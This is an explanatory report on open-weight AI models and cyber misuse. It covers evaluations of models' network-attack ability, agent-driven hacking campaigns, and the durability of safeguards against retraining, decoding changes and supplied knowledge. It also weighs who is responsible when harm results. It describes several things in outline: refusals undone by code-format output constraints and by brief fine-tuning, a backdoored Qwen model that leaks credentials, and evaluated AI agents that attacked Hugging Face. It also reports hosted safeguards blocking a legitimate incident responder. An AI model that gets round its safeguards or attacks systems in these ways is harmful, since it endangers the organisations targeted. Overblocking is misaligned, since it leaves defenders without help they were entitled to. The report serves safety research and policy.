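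On 1 December 2026 AISI reported that two newer closed models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had taken over a simulated network in every completed run. AISI had built the network without planting a route for an attacker, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists substantial caveats: nobody was defending the network, one important Windows protection was off, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026. If open-weight models stayed 4 to 7 months behind, one of them would have this ability between January and April 2027. AISI's warning about prediction applies to that date too, but a developer planning a release for next year could reasonably prepare for it.

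### Which closed model is the right comparison?

GLM-5.2 can add risk even if it performs like Opus 4.6, which was available first. These evaluations measure what models can do, so UK AISI and CAISI switched off the outer safeguards on the US models. A criminal who uses Opus 4.6 has to get past Anthropic's filters and may lose the account, while one with a private copy of GLM-5.2 faces neither obstacle. The size of this marginal risk depends on how well the closed model's safeguards work, and Kapoor and colleagues caution against assuming that they work well.

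Low prices can also add to the risk. AISI estimated that a full run on its simulated network would cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro is weaker than Opus on this network, but a user could start about 70 runs of it for the price of one Opus run. On short tasks that Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro both always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro $0.28. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, so running a private copy could cost much more or less.

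Refusals made little difference in any of these tests. AISI reported that safeguards hardly interfered, though V4-Pro occasionally declined a task. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks, and GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's thirteen scenarios. If a model would have helped anyway, weakening its refusals with an output constraint gives a misuser almost no extra help. Output constraints are a greater concern for requests that a model does refuse. For instance, GLM-5.2 blocks some sensitive biology questions, though CAISI found that it blocks fewer than the US models it was compared with.

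### Recorded misuse

On 29 October 2026 the security company CrowdStrike described the largest known campaign involving a DeepSeek model. A China-linked group that CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda began using an attack framework named ARTEX on 17 October and targeted more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries over the next eleven days. According to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026), the targets included foreign ministries, telecom providers, and US defence and semiconductor companies.

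The number of attacks counted as successful depends on the standard of proof. CrowdStrike's report confirmed the group was active inside nine organisations. The company told the news site CyberScoop that about 140 had been compromised, a figure that includes cases in which it had only moderate confidence, as The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026) explains.

The AI agents made the campaign faster and broader. A CrowdStrike executive said that a person at a keyboard typically enters up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500. National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* quotes CrowdStrike's report, which judged that one operator could probably now try more techniques on more targets at once than by hand. The techniques were familiar. At one Greek government body, the attackers got in with keys that had probably gone unchanged since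 2022. A human chose the targets and stepped in at decision points.

Whether DeepSeek's open weights made a difference is much less clear. ARTEX is a harness, software that gives a language model tools and divides the work among several agents. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* reports that ARTEX's documentation suggests it can also connect to models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Vapor Panda also used a second commercial model, which CrowdStrike couldn't identify. None of these outlets reports which version of DeepSeek the group used, or whether it ran a private copy or sent requests to a hosted service. If it used DeepSeek's own service, the public weights contributed nothing, and DeepSeek could have closed the account. The campaign is good evidence that AI agents help attackers, but it can't be used to estimate the marginal risk of releasing weights.

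Other cases from the same months leave similar gaps.

| Case | Effect | Did the model matter? | How the attackers ran it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storm-0940, a China-aligned group, against ConnectWise Cloud Backup and others; Microsoft's account, October 2026 | High-level cloud access in under three hours in several cases | Yes, for speed | Through ARTEX; model unknown |
| South Korean financial institutions; CrowdStrike's account, 2026 | Attacks probably by one person in China | Unclear | Through ARTEX; model unknown |
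| Educational institutions in Africa and Latin America; Kaspersky's account, November 2026 | Control of administrator accounts three to four days after the agent's installation | Yes, for speed; a human had broken in first | Perhaps on the attackers' own server; model unknown |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Access to some internal datasets and credentials | Yes, agents carried out the whole attack | Closed OpenAI models under evaluation |

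The Kaspersky case is the only one with a hint that the attackers ran their own copy of a model. Help Net Security describes the language model as running on the attackers' own server, which would require downloaded weights. But the description would also fit a server that runs only the attack software and sends requests to a model hosted elsewhere.

OpenAI (2026) traced the Hugging Face attack to its own models, which it was evaluating at the time, so the attack wasn't deliberate misuse. It didn't involve open weights either, but it belongs in the comparison because it shows the kind of harm that can occur even when a company keeps its weights private.

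Counting known cases would probably underestimate the misuse of private copies. CBS News points out that uses of Claude that could support biological weapons work were discovered partly because Anthropic runs a closed system that it can monitor. With a private copy, the evidence has to come from a victim or an investigator. In the Vapor Panda case, CrowdStrike had transcripts of the operator's instructions, which investigators can't count on finding.

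None of these accounts mentions output constraints, and no recorded incident is known to have been traced to one. This is weak evidence of safety, because investigators usually see the commands that reach a victim's network, which don't reveal the decoding settings used to generate them. Constraints may well have been used in these incidents, since agents' tool calls often depend on them. Even if an investigator found one in the attackers' software, they would still have to show that the model would have refused without it.

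### The same skill in attack and defence

Attackers and defenders of software need to know much the same things. Suppose a program sets aside room for a name of 100 characters but never checks the length. A longer name will overwrite the memory next to it, which may crash the program or let an outsider take control of it. Anyone who wants to repair the program or break into it has to notice the missing check and work out which input reaches it. Their work differs only after that, when the defender adds the check and the attacker builds an attack. Even a working attack is useful to the program's maintainers, because they can run it to confirm that their repair works.

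A developer can't train a model to be good at repairing security flaws without also making it better at finding them. A filter also can't reliably distinguish the two uses based on the text of a request. Kapoor and colleagues made this point about closed models, whose operators can see a request to search for flaws but may not know whether the sender owns the software.

Whether attackers or defenders benefit more is disputed. An attacker needs only one flaw, while a defender has to deal with all of them. But defenders have better access to their own systems and can scan them continuously, which Kapoor and colleagues expected to favour them. This access helps only defenders who act on what they find, and many organisations are slow to do so, as the Greek body's unchanged keys illustrate.

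The clearest example of defensive use comes from Hugging Face. After the July attack, its security team had to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. The team first tried leading models through commercial services, but the analysis required submitting large amounts of real attack code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says these safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The team instead ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and finished in hours what would usually take days. This also avoided sending the stolen credentials in the log to an outside provider.

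GLM-5.2 scored only 24% on ExploitBench, so a model can be good enough for this kind of investigation and still be far from the best at building attacks. That is encouraging if the goal is to keep the defensive benefit of open weights while limiting the risk. But this is a single case, reported by the company that runs the main site for sharing open models.

Benefits, like harms, should be compared with what would have happened without the model. Without GLM-5.2, Hugging Face could have had human analysts read the log, which would have taken longer, or asked a provider to lift the block for a verified customer. The benefit of the open-weight model was the time it saved, which matters a great deal during an attack. If closed providers start giving vetted responders quick access, this advantage will shrink, although some companies will still want to keep their logs in-house.

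In a letter that same month, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, acknowledged that open-weight models carry "real and distinct risks" but urged policymakers not to prohibit them, arguing that defenders need models comparable to those attackers have. Some signatories profit from open weights; NVIDIA, for example, sells chips that run them. Hugging Face drew a narrower lesson from its own experience, advising defenders to choose and vet, before an incident, a model they can run themselves. It added that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

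## Which safeguards still work when the user runs the model?

Someone with a private copy of a model can change how it decodes, change its weights, or supply knowledge it lacks by pasting text into the prompt. A safeguard that survives one of these changes may fail completely against another.

### Filters shipped with the weights

A developer can publish a model with an input filter, which checks each request before it reaches the model, and an output filter, which checks each answer before it reaches the user. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) points out that neither filter can constrain a malicious user who holds the weights.

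The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* still finds filters useful against accidental harm and unsophisticated misusers, and as components that developers can add to their products. For example, in a coding assistant that returns only code, an output filter checks the finished code regardless of the decoding rules used. If the filter flags the code, the developer's software can withhold it and show the customer an error.

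An external filter also keeps working after the builder fine-tunes the model, because it is separate from the model, and an input filter checks any document that a customer pastes in. So although external filters are the easiest safeguard to remove, they cover the most cases for an operator who leaves them on. It is unclear how well they work on code, because no published study seems to have measured whether shipped filters recognise harmful code written under an output constraint. A filter trained mainly on conversation could miss it. Filters also raise false alarms, as Hugging Face found when commercial providers blocked its investigation of the July attack, so a builder whose customers work in security may have a legitimate reason to loosen them.

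### Refusal training

Developers train a model to refuse using harmful requests paired with refusals, and usually reinforce the behaviour with human ratings of the model's answers. This training makes the model very likely to begin its response to a harmful request with the opening words of a refusal, but the knowledge needed for a harmful answer stays in the weights.

Decoding can undo a refusal without changing the weights. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code* found that ordinary code-format constraints can do this. Retraining can also undo a refusal. Casper and colleagues report that standard safety training has consistently been undone within dozens of steps of adversarial fine-tuning, where each step adjusts the weights once, based on a small batch of examples. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research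 explaining that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" around abilities the model already has. Removing the wrapper takes little data because the model has nothing new to learn.

O'Brien and colleagues cite evidence that models often fail to behave safely once they have search tools, even though a model can in principle decline to use a pasted-in document just as it can decline to answer from memory.

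*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) treats accidental removal of a safeguard by an ordinary user as an average-case safety problem, and stopping every adversary as a worst-case security problem. Refusal training still helps with ordinary use, but a developer shouldn't rely on it to stop a determined operator with a private copy of the model.

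In unlearning, the developer trains a finished model further to erase a body of knowledge, so that the model fails at a harmful task instead of declining it. Casper and colleagues found that unlearning can usually be undone as quickly as refusal training. Qi and colleagues found that supposedly unlearned information often remains in the model in a form that is easy to recover.

### Training a model to resist retraining

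Tamper-resistant training tries to make a safeguard last after the weights are public. One of the best-known methods, Tamper Attack Resistance or TAR, first applies unlearning and then rehearses the attack. During training, the developer simulates someone fine-tuning the model to recover the lost knowledge, measures how much comes back, and adjusts the original weights so that the next attempt recovers less. In outline, the method looks for

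$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{a}\big[L_{\text{safety}}(a(\theta))\big] + \lambda\, L_{\text{ability}}(\theta)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $a(\theta)$ for the weights after a simulated attack $a$. $L_{\text{safety}}$ is large when the attacked model has regained the unwanted knowledge. $L_{\text{ability}}$ is large when the model has lost useful abilities, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. The average covers only attacks that the developer simulates. Casper and colleagues suspect that training against a wider variety would make the protection more general.

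*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced TAR and called it the first method to withstand the paper's rigorous testing. It tested TAR against 28 simulated adversaries and claimed resistance to up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. A rival method, RepNoise, pushes the model's internal representation of harmful material towards random noise. Its developers reported that a protected model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

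Qi and colleagues retested both methods on models that the developers had published. They mostly used the kinds of attack that each method had claimed to withstand, and varied small details of the test. Some of the claims failed because results varied between random runs, and others failed under a different implementation of the same procedure or a slightly changed evaluation prompt. They also found that a test can easily miss a safeguard's side effects on the model. They credit both methods as early progress that may still make attacks harder, and criticize claims that go beyond the evidence.

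One proposal is to state the limits of claims about a model the way ratings for burglar-resistant safes do. A TL-15 rating means that a safe withstands an expert with a limited set of common tools for fifteen minutes. A claim about a model could likewise name the kinds of modification tested, the amount of retraining, and the number of repeated attempts.

*A Few Steps Further* (2026) extended the test from two defences to six, chosen from the fifteen it catalogued. It tracked harmfulness and general ability throughout retraining, rather than stopping at a fixed point, and found that the protection eroded. The stopping point matters because the attacker decides how long to retrain. According to Casper and colleagues, the best independently confirmed result is resistance to only several hundred steps of retraining. Models protected by methods that last longer tend to lose much of their general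 knowledge and fluency.

Retraining is also only one of the changes a user can make. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that someone running a model privately may not need to alter its weights, since manipulating its prompts or internal representations takes far fewer resources. The same argument applies to decoding. A developer could make refusals very hard to train away and still leave them vulnerable to a constraint on the model's output.

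### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

Training-data filtering avoids this problem by removing dangerous material before the model can learn from it. *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI's blog post about the study by O'Brien and colleagues, gives the example of a model that hasn't learned how to make a bomb. Such a model is unlikely to help much in making one even if it never refuses, and no output constraint will supply the missing information.

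O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters and 550 billion tokens of training text. The models shared an architecture but differed in how strictly the researchers had filtered biology that could bear on weapons out of the training data. To avoid handling dangerous material, the researchers used WMDP-Bio, a public benchmark whose questions cover related but fairly harmless facts.

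The filter had up to two stages. The first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a blocklist. In the second, a small language model classified the flagged documents by whether they really concerned the target subject. The strictest version skipped the second stage and dropped every flagged document, about 8.4% of the main training set. A milder version used the second stage in the final phase of training and so kept more harmless science. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

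Missing knowledge was hard to measure because always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original multiple-choice questions, whereas random guessing among four options should score 25%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore discarded questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also tested the models in a second format, where the model rates each answer without seeing the others, and the filtered models scored no better than chance. On the remaining multiple-choice questions, the filtered models scored lower than the unfiltered model but slightly higher than models treated with circuit breaking, a safeguard added after training that disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful material.

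The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of retraining on the missing subject, more than ten times as much as the safeguards added after training had withstood. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge, but it quickly made circuit breaking ineffective. A product builder who fine-tunes on company documents is therefore less likely to undo filtering by accident than circuit breaking.

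O'Brien and colleagues don't consider 10,000 steps many in absolute terms. Anyone who can run a hundred steps can run thousands more for little extra money. They think suitable training text may be the tighter limit, noting that the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. They also say nobody understands well how the effort put into such a dataset relates to the damage it does.

The study found no loss of ability outside biology. In its own filtering experiment, Anthropic also reported no significant drop on standard tests of general knowledge, code and prose. The model's score on a test of harmful capabilities fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so filtering removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing (2.9 of 8.7 percentage points).

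Later work suggests that developers can make removed knowledge harder to restore than filtering alone does. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical text out of the training data and also interrupted ordinary training with steps that made the model worse at predicting medical text. At one billion parameters, retraining this model to match an unfiltered one on medical papers took more than 20 times as much text as retraining a model that had only been filtered. Stronger suppression reduces performance somewhat on the data the model is meant to retain, although this trade-off improved as models grew. The experiment concerned medicine, so it doesn't show whether the method would leave a code model good at programming.

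### When the user supplies the missing knowledge

A filtered model can still use information it never learned if the user supplies it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers and asked them with and without the relevant summary in the prompt. Given the summary, the filtered models answered well. Circuit breaking did better because it also impaired the models' use of harmful text in the prompt, and the researchers recommend combining it with filtering. But none of the defences they tested held when an attacker could both retrain the model and supply the text.

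One reply is that a person who has already found the right passage hardly needs a model to read it back. O'Brien and colleagues make this point about search tools, which people can use directly. The argument works well for a single fact but less well for a long task that combines many sources. Casper and colleagues observe that human experts search the web more effectively than novices, and that the same may be true of models. If so, a model without the relevant knowledge would still be less helpful than a knowledgeable one with the same search tool, though they know of no direct test in large models.

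This weakness is unusually serious for code models because coding agents routinely read supplied text, such as manuals, bug reports and other people's programs. A developer can't turn that ability off without ruining the product.

Filtering also does little to improve general behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues contrast their result with studies that removed toxic or broadly harmful text, where the filtered models were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. They hypothesise that filtering works on precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, whereas a tendency such as complying with harmful requests does not depend on such knowledge. A filtered model may therefore comply readily with anything it still knows how to do. Casper and colleagues add that one attempt at filtering was ineffective when researchers applied it to OpenAI's gpt-oss, which suggests that the details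 of a filter matter a great deal.

### Why is cyber knowledge harder to filter?

Developers can sometimes filter biological training data by categories that biologists already use. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the developers of Evo 2, a genome model, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, excluded a large set of viral proteins. No comparable category separates dangerous code from ordinary code, because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge.

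The LessWrong forum post *on excluding dangerous information from training* calls filtering technically fairly straightforward and proposes removing material on specific vulnerabilities, common classes of flaw, attack techniques and security tools. But its list also includes fuzzers, which developers run on their own software, and operating system protections against attacks. A model trained without this material would probably write less secure code and be worse at repairing it. Filtering out dangerous biology can also remove ordinary biology, but this kind of side effect matters more for a code model because ordinary programming is its main purpose.

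*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) reports the same closeness between harmless and hazardous knowledge with a different method, which puts a marker before hazardous sentences in the training text instead of deleting them. For biology, general encyclopedia text was enough to preserve the model's other knowledge. For cybersecurity, where harmless knowledge lies closer to the hazardous content, the researchers had to add 4,173 other security documents to the 849 with marked passages because the model was otherwise prone to refuse too much. They drew their line between hands-on offensive work and conceptual or defensive discussion. Even that line is uncertain, since their list of practical keywords includes nmap, a network scanner that administrators use on their own systems.

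*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) notes that unwanted passages often sit inside otherwise harmless documents, so dropping whole documents can remove too much good data. Filtering token by token could let a developer filter out a few risky lines from a programming manual and keep the rest. It wouldn't help when the same line has both harmful and legitimate uses.

Filtering security reasoning out of the training data could weaken a model's hacking without ruining its programming, because the two skills only partly overlap. *Feyospace-v1* (2026) compared models on capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player has to break into a prepared target. The starting model scored 19.7% on one set of exercises, and two models built from it scored 4.8% and 23.4% after different further training. The paper concludes that training focused on coding doesn't reliably carry over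 to these exercises unless the data also teach security reasoning. The case for filtering is still an inference, because the study tested the effect of adding training, not of removing data.

The most direct 2026 test of filtering for cyber knowledge comes from Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. They trained models of 800 million parameters on web text, general code and scientific papers, with or without separate collections on cybersecurity, virology, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. They scored each model by comparing it with a baseline trained on everything:

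$$\text{compute ratio} = \frac{\text{training the baseline needs to predict the subject as well as the model does}}{\text{the baseline's full training}}$$

A ratio of 1 means the model predicts text on the subject as well as the finished baseline, and 0.5 means it predicts only as well as the baseline halfway through training. Filtering lowered the average ratio across the restricted subjects, and the average stayed low after brief retraining. Performance on general text and code stayed near the baseline's.

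The result is encouraging, but the test conditions were far from those of a released code model. The cybersecurity collection consisted of research papers, and the score measured how well a model predicted such papers, not whether it could carry out attacks. Qwen3-Coder-Next has 100 times as many parameters as the model tested. The retraining used about half a million tokens, roughly 1/600 of the number O'Brien and colleagues used, and Roland and colleagues expect even filtered models to recover partially if an adversary has much more data.

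Scarce training data may also be a weaker safeguard in cybersecurity than in biology, where the difficulty of assembling text might hold back someone retraining a model. Largely by filtering the web, researchers gathered 11.8 billion tokens of cybersecurity text for *RedSage*, an assistant for security staff, although only part of that text concerns offence.

### Withholding part of a model

A developer who filters training data must either give every user a model with the same knowledge or train each version separately. Roland and colleagues designed GRAM to avoid this choice. It adds a small module for each sensitive subject to every layer of the model. When the model trains on cybersecurity text, the cybersecurity module always learns from it, while the shared part of the network learns only some of the time. On general text, training occasionally switches on a module at random, so that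 the shared part works well with or without it. Deleting a module after training removes most of what the model learned about that subject.

With four modules, one training run can produce 16 combinations of abilities. Before an open release, the developer would have to delete the sensitive modules, because users who received them could leave them on. The developer could keep the full model on its own service for vetted customers. This wouldn't suit an organisation that needs a private copy with offensive security knowledge, as Hugging Face arguably did when it analysed real attack code.

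In the 800-million-parameter experiment, GRAM removed the restricted subjects about as well as filtering did and resisted the same small amount of retraining. With an unlearning method, retraining brought the restricted knowledge back to near the baseline. When the researchers hid the labels on half the training data, GRAM isolated the subjects better than filtering did, because unlabelled text still tended to teach the relevant module. This could be valuable for code, which is hard to label, but the researchers removed labels at random, whereas real labelling mistakes would probably cluster around difficult cases.

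Removal is still partial. In a preliminary test on children's stories, with a model of only 26 million parameters, one deleted topic had a compute ratio of 0.61, compared with 0.65 after filtering. Roland and colleagues also trained models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, with virology as the subject to remove. The gap between the restricted models and the baseline widened with size, but the larger restricted models still contained more virology knowledge than the smaller ones. In an accompanying post, Roland and colleagues call the work preliminary and say that Anthropic, which collaborated on it, has not applied it to its production models. They also leave open how to train a GRAM model to follow instructions, which any coding assistant has to do.

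### How each safeguard holds up

In the table, "untested" means no published test of that combination is known, even where there is good reason to expect a particular result.

| Safeguard | User changes decoding | User changes the weights | User supplies missing knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| External filter, left on | Untested with output constraints; should still read the result | Unaffected, because it is separate | Untested; an input filter can at least read the text |
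| External filter, switched off | No protection | No protection | No protection |
| Refusal training | Can fail under ordinary code-format constraints | Fails within dozens of steps; harmless fine-tuning can also weaken it | Often weaker when the model has search tools |
| Unlearning and tamper-resistant training | Untested with output constraints | Fails within dozens to several hundred steps in independent tests | Circuit breaking held in one biology test, but not when combined with retraining |
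| Data filtering, biology | Untested; a constraint can't add knowledge | Resisted up to 10,000 steps at 6.9 billion parameters | Fails |
| Data filtering, cybersecurity | Untested; a constraint can't add knowledge | Resisted a small amount of retraining at 800 million parameters | Untested |
| Filtering plus suppression, medicine | Untested | Over 20 times the retraining needed after filtering alone, at 1 billion parameters | Untested |
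| Modular withholding, module deleted | Untested | Similar to filtering against a small amount of retraining; up to 5 billion parameters for virology, 800 million for cybersecurity | Untested |

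## Who is responsible when a downstream user causes harm?

Many safeguards that still work after release work only if someone chooses to run them. When no one does, and a model helps someone write a harmful program, the developer, the host and the product builder could each have acted differently. The person who set out to do harm is always to blame, but how much responsibility the others share is disputed. One party's fault doesn't have to reduce another's. For example, a host that ignored obvious abuse is at fault, but the abuser is no less guilty as a result.

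### Four grounds for responsibility

Arguments about responsibility for misuse tend to rest on four grounds:

- Control: people answer for the choices they made, such as which constraint to set or whether to publish the weights.
- Foreseeability: they answer for harm they expected, or that a careful person in their place would have expected.
- Ability to prevent: they answer for harm they could have stopped at reasonable cost, even if they had no part in starting it.
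- Benefit: those who gain from an activity should bear some of the cost when it goes wrong, so that the victims don't bear all of it.

When a company runs its own closed model, all four grounds point to that company, because it knows the model, controls the service and takes the customers' money. With open weights, the grounds can point to different parties. A developer may foresee misuse that it can no longer stop. A builder may control a setting without knowing that it affects refusals. A host may be able to block a request even though it neither trained the model nor chose the customer's constraint.

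Benefiting from a model is probably the weakest ground, on its own, for holding someone responsible for harm. Hugging Face gained a great deal from using GLM-5.2 to investigate the July attack, but nobody would hold it responsible for what strangers do with that model. Benefit is more useful for deciding who should pay for precautions, since a host that earns money on every request can afford to filter requests. Developers also differ in how they benefit. DeepSeek released V4 Flash 0731 under the MIT licence and may earn nothing from a copy used to cause harm, whereas Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 lets it negotiate terms with large hosts.

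### Responsibility that follows control

Dries Buytaert, the founder of the open-source web publishing system Drupal, has made the fullest case for basing responsibility on control. *Responsibility follows control*, his July 2026 essay on dri.es, argues that open weights divide up decisions that a closed provider makes alone, and that each party should answer for the decisions it still makes. In his view, the developer answers for training, testing, documentation and the release itself. A distributor such as Hugging Face answers for what it tells people about a model's origin and for checking the files. Whoever builds a product with the model answers for the data and tools the product can reach, and the user answers for deliberate misuse.

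The view makes practical sense. A model in a coding agent can write a command that deletes a database, but the command runs only if the agent, the computer and the database all permit it. Whoever set those permissions had the last chance to prevent the loss and knew far more about the database than the model's developer. The view is also fair to people who publish their work. As Buytaert points out, nobody blames the Drupal project when a site owner uses its code to run a fraudulent website.

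Buytaert compares AI with road safety, where separate rules apply to carmakers, drivers and bars. In many US states, a bar can be liable for serving a visibly intoxicated customer who later hurts someone. That liability depends on foreseeability as well as control, because the bar controls every drink it sells but is liable only for those sold to people whose condition the staff could see. Buytaert accepts that control isn't all that matters. He values it because it shows who could still have changed the outcome, so his version of control already includes much of the ability to prevent harm.

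### The case for asking more of the developer

Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that increasingly capable open-weight models become harder to control because nobody can revoke or update the weights after release. Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it has a commercial interest in this argument, but he is right that release is irreversible. NVIDIA replied that misuse risks are not unique to open systems and need managing wherever people deploy advanced AI. That is true, but it leaves open who will manage those risks once the developer can't.

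Irreversibility is one of three reasons to expect more of developers. The second is that the developer knows more about the model, having chosen the training data, run the safety tests and perhaps studied the model before it learned to refuse. It is also the only party that could have left dangerous knowledge out of the training data. The third reason is scale. Tse and colleagues warn that when many applications depend on a few base models, an unresolved flaw can cause failures in all of them at once. One careful decision by the developer may therefore prevent more harm than separate precautions by thousands of builders. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* adds that the dangers may become clear only after a major misuse, and calls for standards with clear thresholds for open release.

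One problem with a strict control view, which ties responsibility to control over each use, is that a developer could escape responsibility by choosing to give up control. Suppose two companies train identical models. The first keeps its weights private, filters requests and bans misusers, so it is responsible for any abuse it carelessly lets through. The second publishes its weights and can do nothing about later abuse, so under this view it would not be responsible for that abuse.

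Buytaert avoids this result by treating the release as a decision that the developer controls and must answer for. He also concedes that a release could be the last moment at which anyone has meaningful control. But careful and careless developers both control their releases, so control only identifies the decision to examine. Judging that decision requires asking what the developer knew about the model, what it should have tested, and whether it had a safer way to release it. How much blame the decision deserves depends largely on how foreseeable the harm was.

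The developer knows the model better than anyone else at release, but it doesn't know which constraints a builder will set, who the builder's customers are or what tools the product can reach. Buytaert warns that rules only the largest laboratories can satisfy might shield them from competition without making anyone safer. Customers often want the control that comes with open weights. The companies behind the July 2026 industry letter, which Microsoft published, present this control as a benefit because customers can adapt a model to their needs and deploy it where they like. A customer who accepts that control also takes on some responsibility, provided they had a fair chance to learn what they were taking on.

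### Dividing up the precautions

Another approach is to ask who is best placed to take each precaution. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, researchers and civil society groups, took this approach after a workshop with GitHub in April 2024. Its *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* (2024) lists fifteen measures and assigns them to developers, "adapters" who modify models, hosting services (including download sites) and product builders.

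Developers are a lead party for twelve of the fifteen measures, product builders for six, hosting services for five and adapters for one. Developers lead alone on seven, including filtering the training data, testing for misuse before release and giving guidance to builders. Hosting services and builders lead on punishing violations because they have accounts to suspend. Although the list spreads tasks across the whole chain, developers have the most, largely because so many of the tasks come before release. However, these counts don't measure how hard or important each task is, and the list reflects only an initial consensus from one workshop.

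The Partnership on AI also separates deliberate misuse from "reckless use", meaning misguided or uninformed actions. Better guidance can prevent reckless use but not deliberate misuse. The Partnership warns that in a long chain, responsibility can end up "falling through the cracks". For example, a relay may assume that the host filters the requests it forwards, while the host assumes that the relay knows its customers.

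In October 2026 Microsoft and NVIDIA published joint guidance for organisations that run open-weight models. Scovetta (2026) announced it for Microsoft in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments*. According to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, the companies warn that these organisations may have to supply the controls that an AI provider would otherwise handle, because the provider's safeguards "are no longer universally enforceable". The guidance sorts the dangers into five categories and 30 more specific types. It recommends several layers of protection that an organisation can update quickly: input filters, output moderation, access restrictions, rate limits and human oversight.

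Under the guidance, organisations should also establish where a model came from before they test how it behaves. They should check cryptographic signatures to confirm that the file matches the one the developer published, and record a missing signature as an open risk. Researchers at ProjectDiscovery demonstrated the risk of tampering by hiding a backdoor in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using a public dataset and a rented GPU. When they ran the altered model in a coding agent, the trigger caused it to leak a project's credentials. If someone spread a copy like that, Alibaba would bear little responsibility for the backdoor, but a builder can check for tampering only if the developer signed the original files.

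This is advice about who can act, and it doesn't follow that the organisation is to blame whenever something goes wrong. A bank with a security department can run all five layers. A three-person company may not be able to, although it could choose a host that filters requests for it. NVIDIA and Microsoft, which wrote the guidance, also gain when organisations run open models, because NVIDIA sells the chips and Microsoft rents out the servers and sells security products. Their interest is a reason not to treat the guidance as a neutral division of responsibility, though it doesn't make the advice wrong.

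### One harmful program under four arrangements

Suppose someone planning to demand a ransom asks a code model for a program that encrypts an organisation's files. With an ordinary output constraint switched on, the model complies where it would otherwise have refused, and the program locks a small clinic out of its records. The criminal is responsible on every ground, so the table compares only the other parties.

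| Arrangement | Control | Foreseeability | Ability to prevent | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own service | Developer chose which constraints to offer | Developer | Developer, at any time | Developer |
| Outside host | Host chose which constraints to allow; developer chose to release | Both in general; host more specifically if it saw warning signs | Host, at any time; developer, before release | Host; developer if the licence brings in money |
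| Product built on the model | Builder set the constraint; developer chose to release | Depends on warnings and testing | Builder and any host, at any time; developer, before release | Builder and any host |
| Private copy | Developer chose to release | Developer, in general terms | Developer, before release | Developer, perhaps through reputation |

When the developer runs the model on its own service, the criminal is the only other party it can blame. But it owes the clinic only reasonable care. If it filtered requests sensibly, tested its constraints and closed the account promptly, one success by a determined criminal doesn't prove that it was negligent.

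When another company hosts the model, that company becomes responsible for the daily precautions. NVIDIA says that it neither owns nor developed DeepSeek V4 Flash. That is a fair answer to complaints about how DeepSeek trained the model, but a poor one to complaints about filtering, because NVIDIA runs the server. DeepSeek's share of the responsibility depends on what it tested and disclosed before release.

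The four grounds for responsibility lead to the most different conclusions when the criminal runs a private copy of the model. Nobody except the criminal could have intervened on the day of the attack. The developer could foresee that someone would eventually misuse the model, but not this attack on this clinic. Its ability to prevent the harm depends on marginal risk, which is small if the criminal could have downloaded an equally capable model elsewhere. A developer that released a dangerous model without testing it is therefore easier to fault on foreseeability than on prevention.

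If the criminal used a copy of the model from which a third party had removed the refusals, that third party shares the blame, and the site that distributed the copy may too. The Partnership on AI asks distributors to act on reports of abuse and to make models built for harm harder to find.

### The builder who wanted valid code

In the third arrangement, the builder may have switched on a format requirement only to get valid code. On a strict control view, that builder is the responsible party because it chose the setting. A second builder might choose the same setting knowing that it would weaken refusals. Both had the same control, but almost everyone would blame the second far more, because blame also depends on what a builder knew or should have known.

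Responsibility depends partly on what the developer had told builders. Zhang, Lu and Li's work on code-format constraints has been public since June 2026, and a developer with safety researchers on its staff could reasonably be expected to follow such work, but a small software company could not. No published survey seems to show how many developers warn builders that constraints can affect refusals. Developers already give advice on decoding, such as DeepSeek's recommendations on temperature and top-p, so adding a warning would take very little effort.

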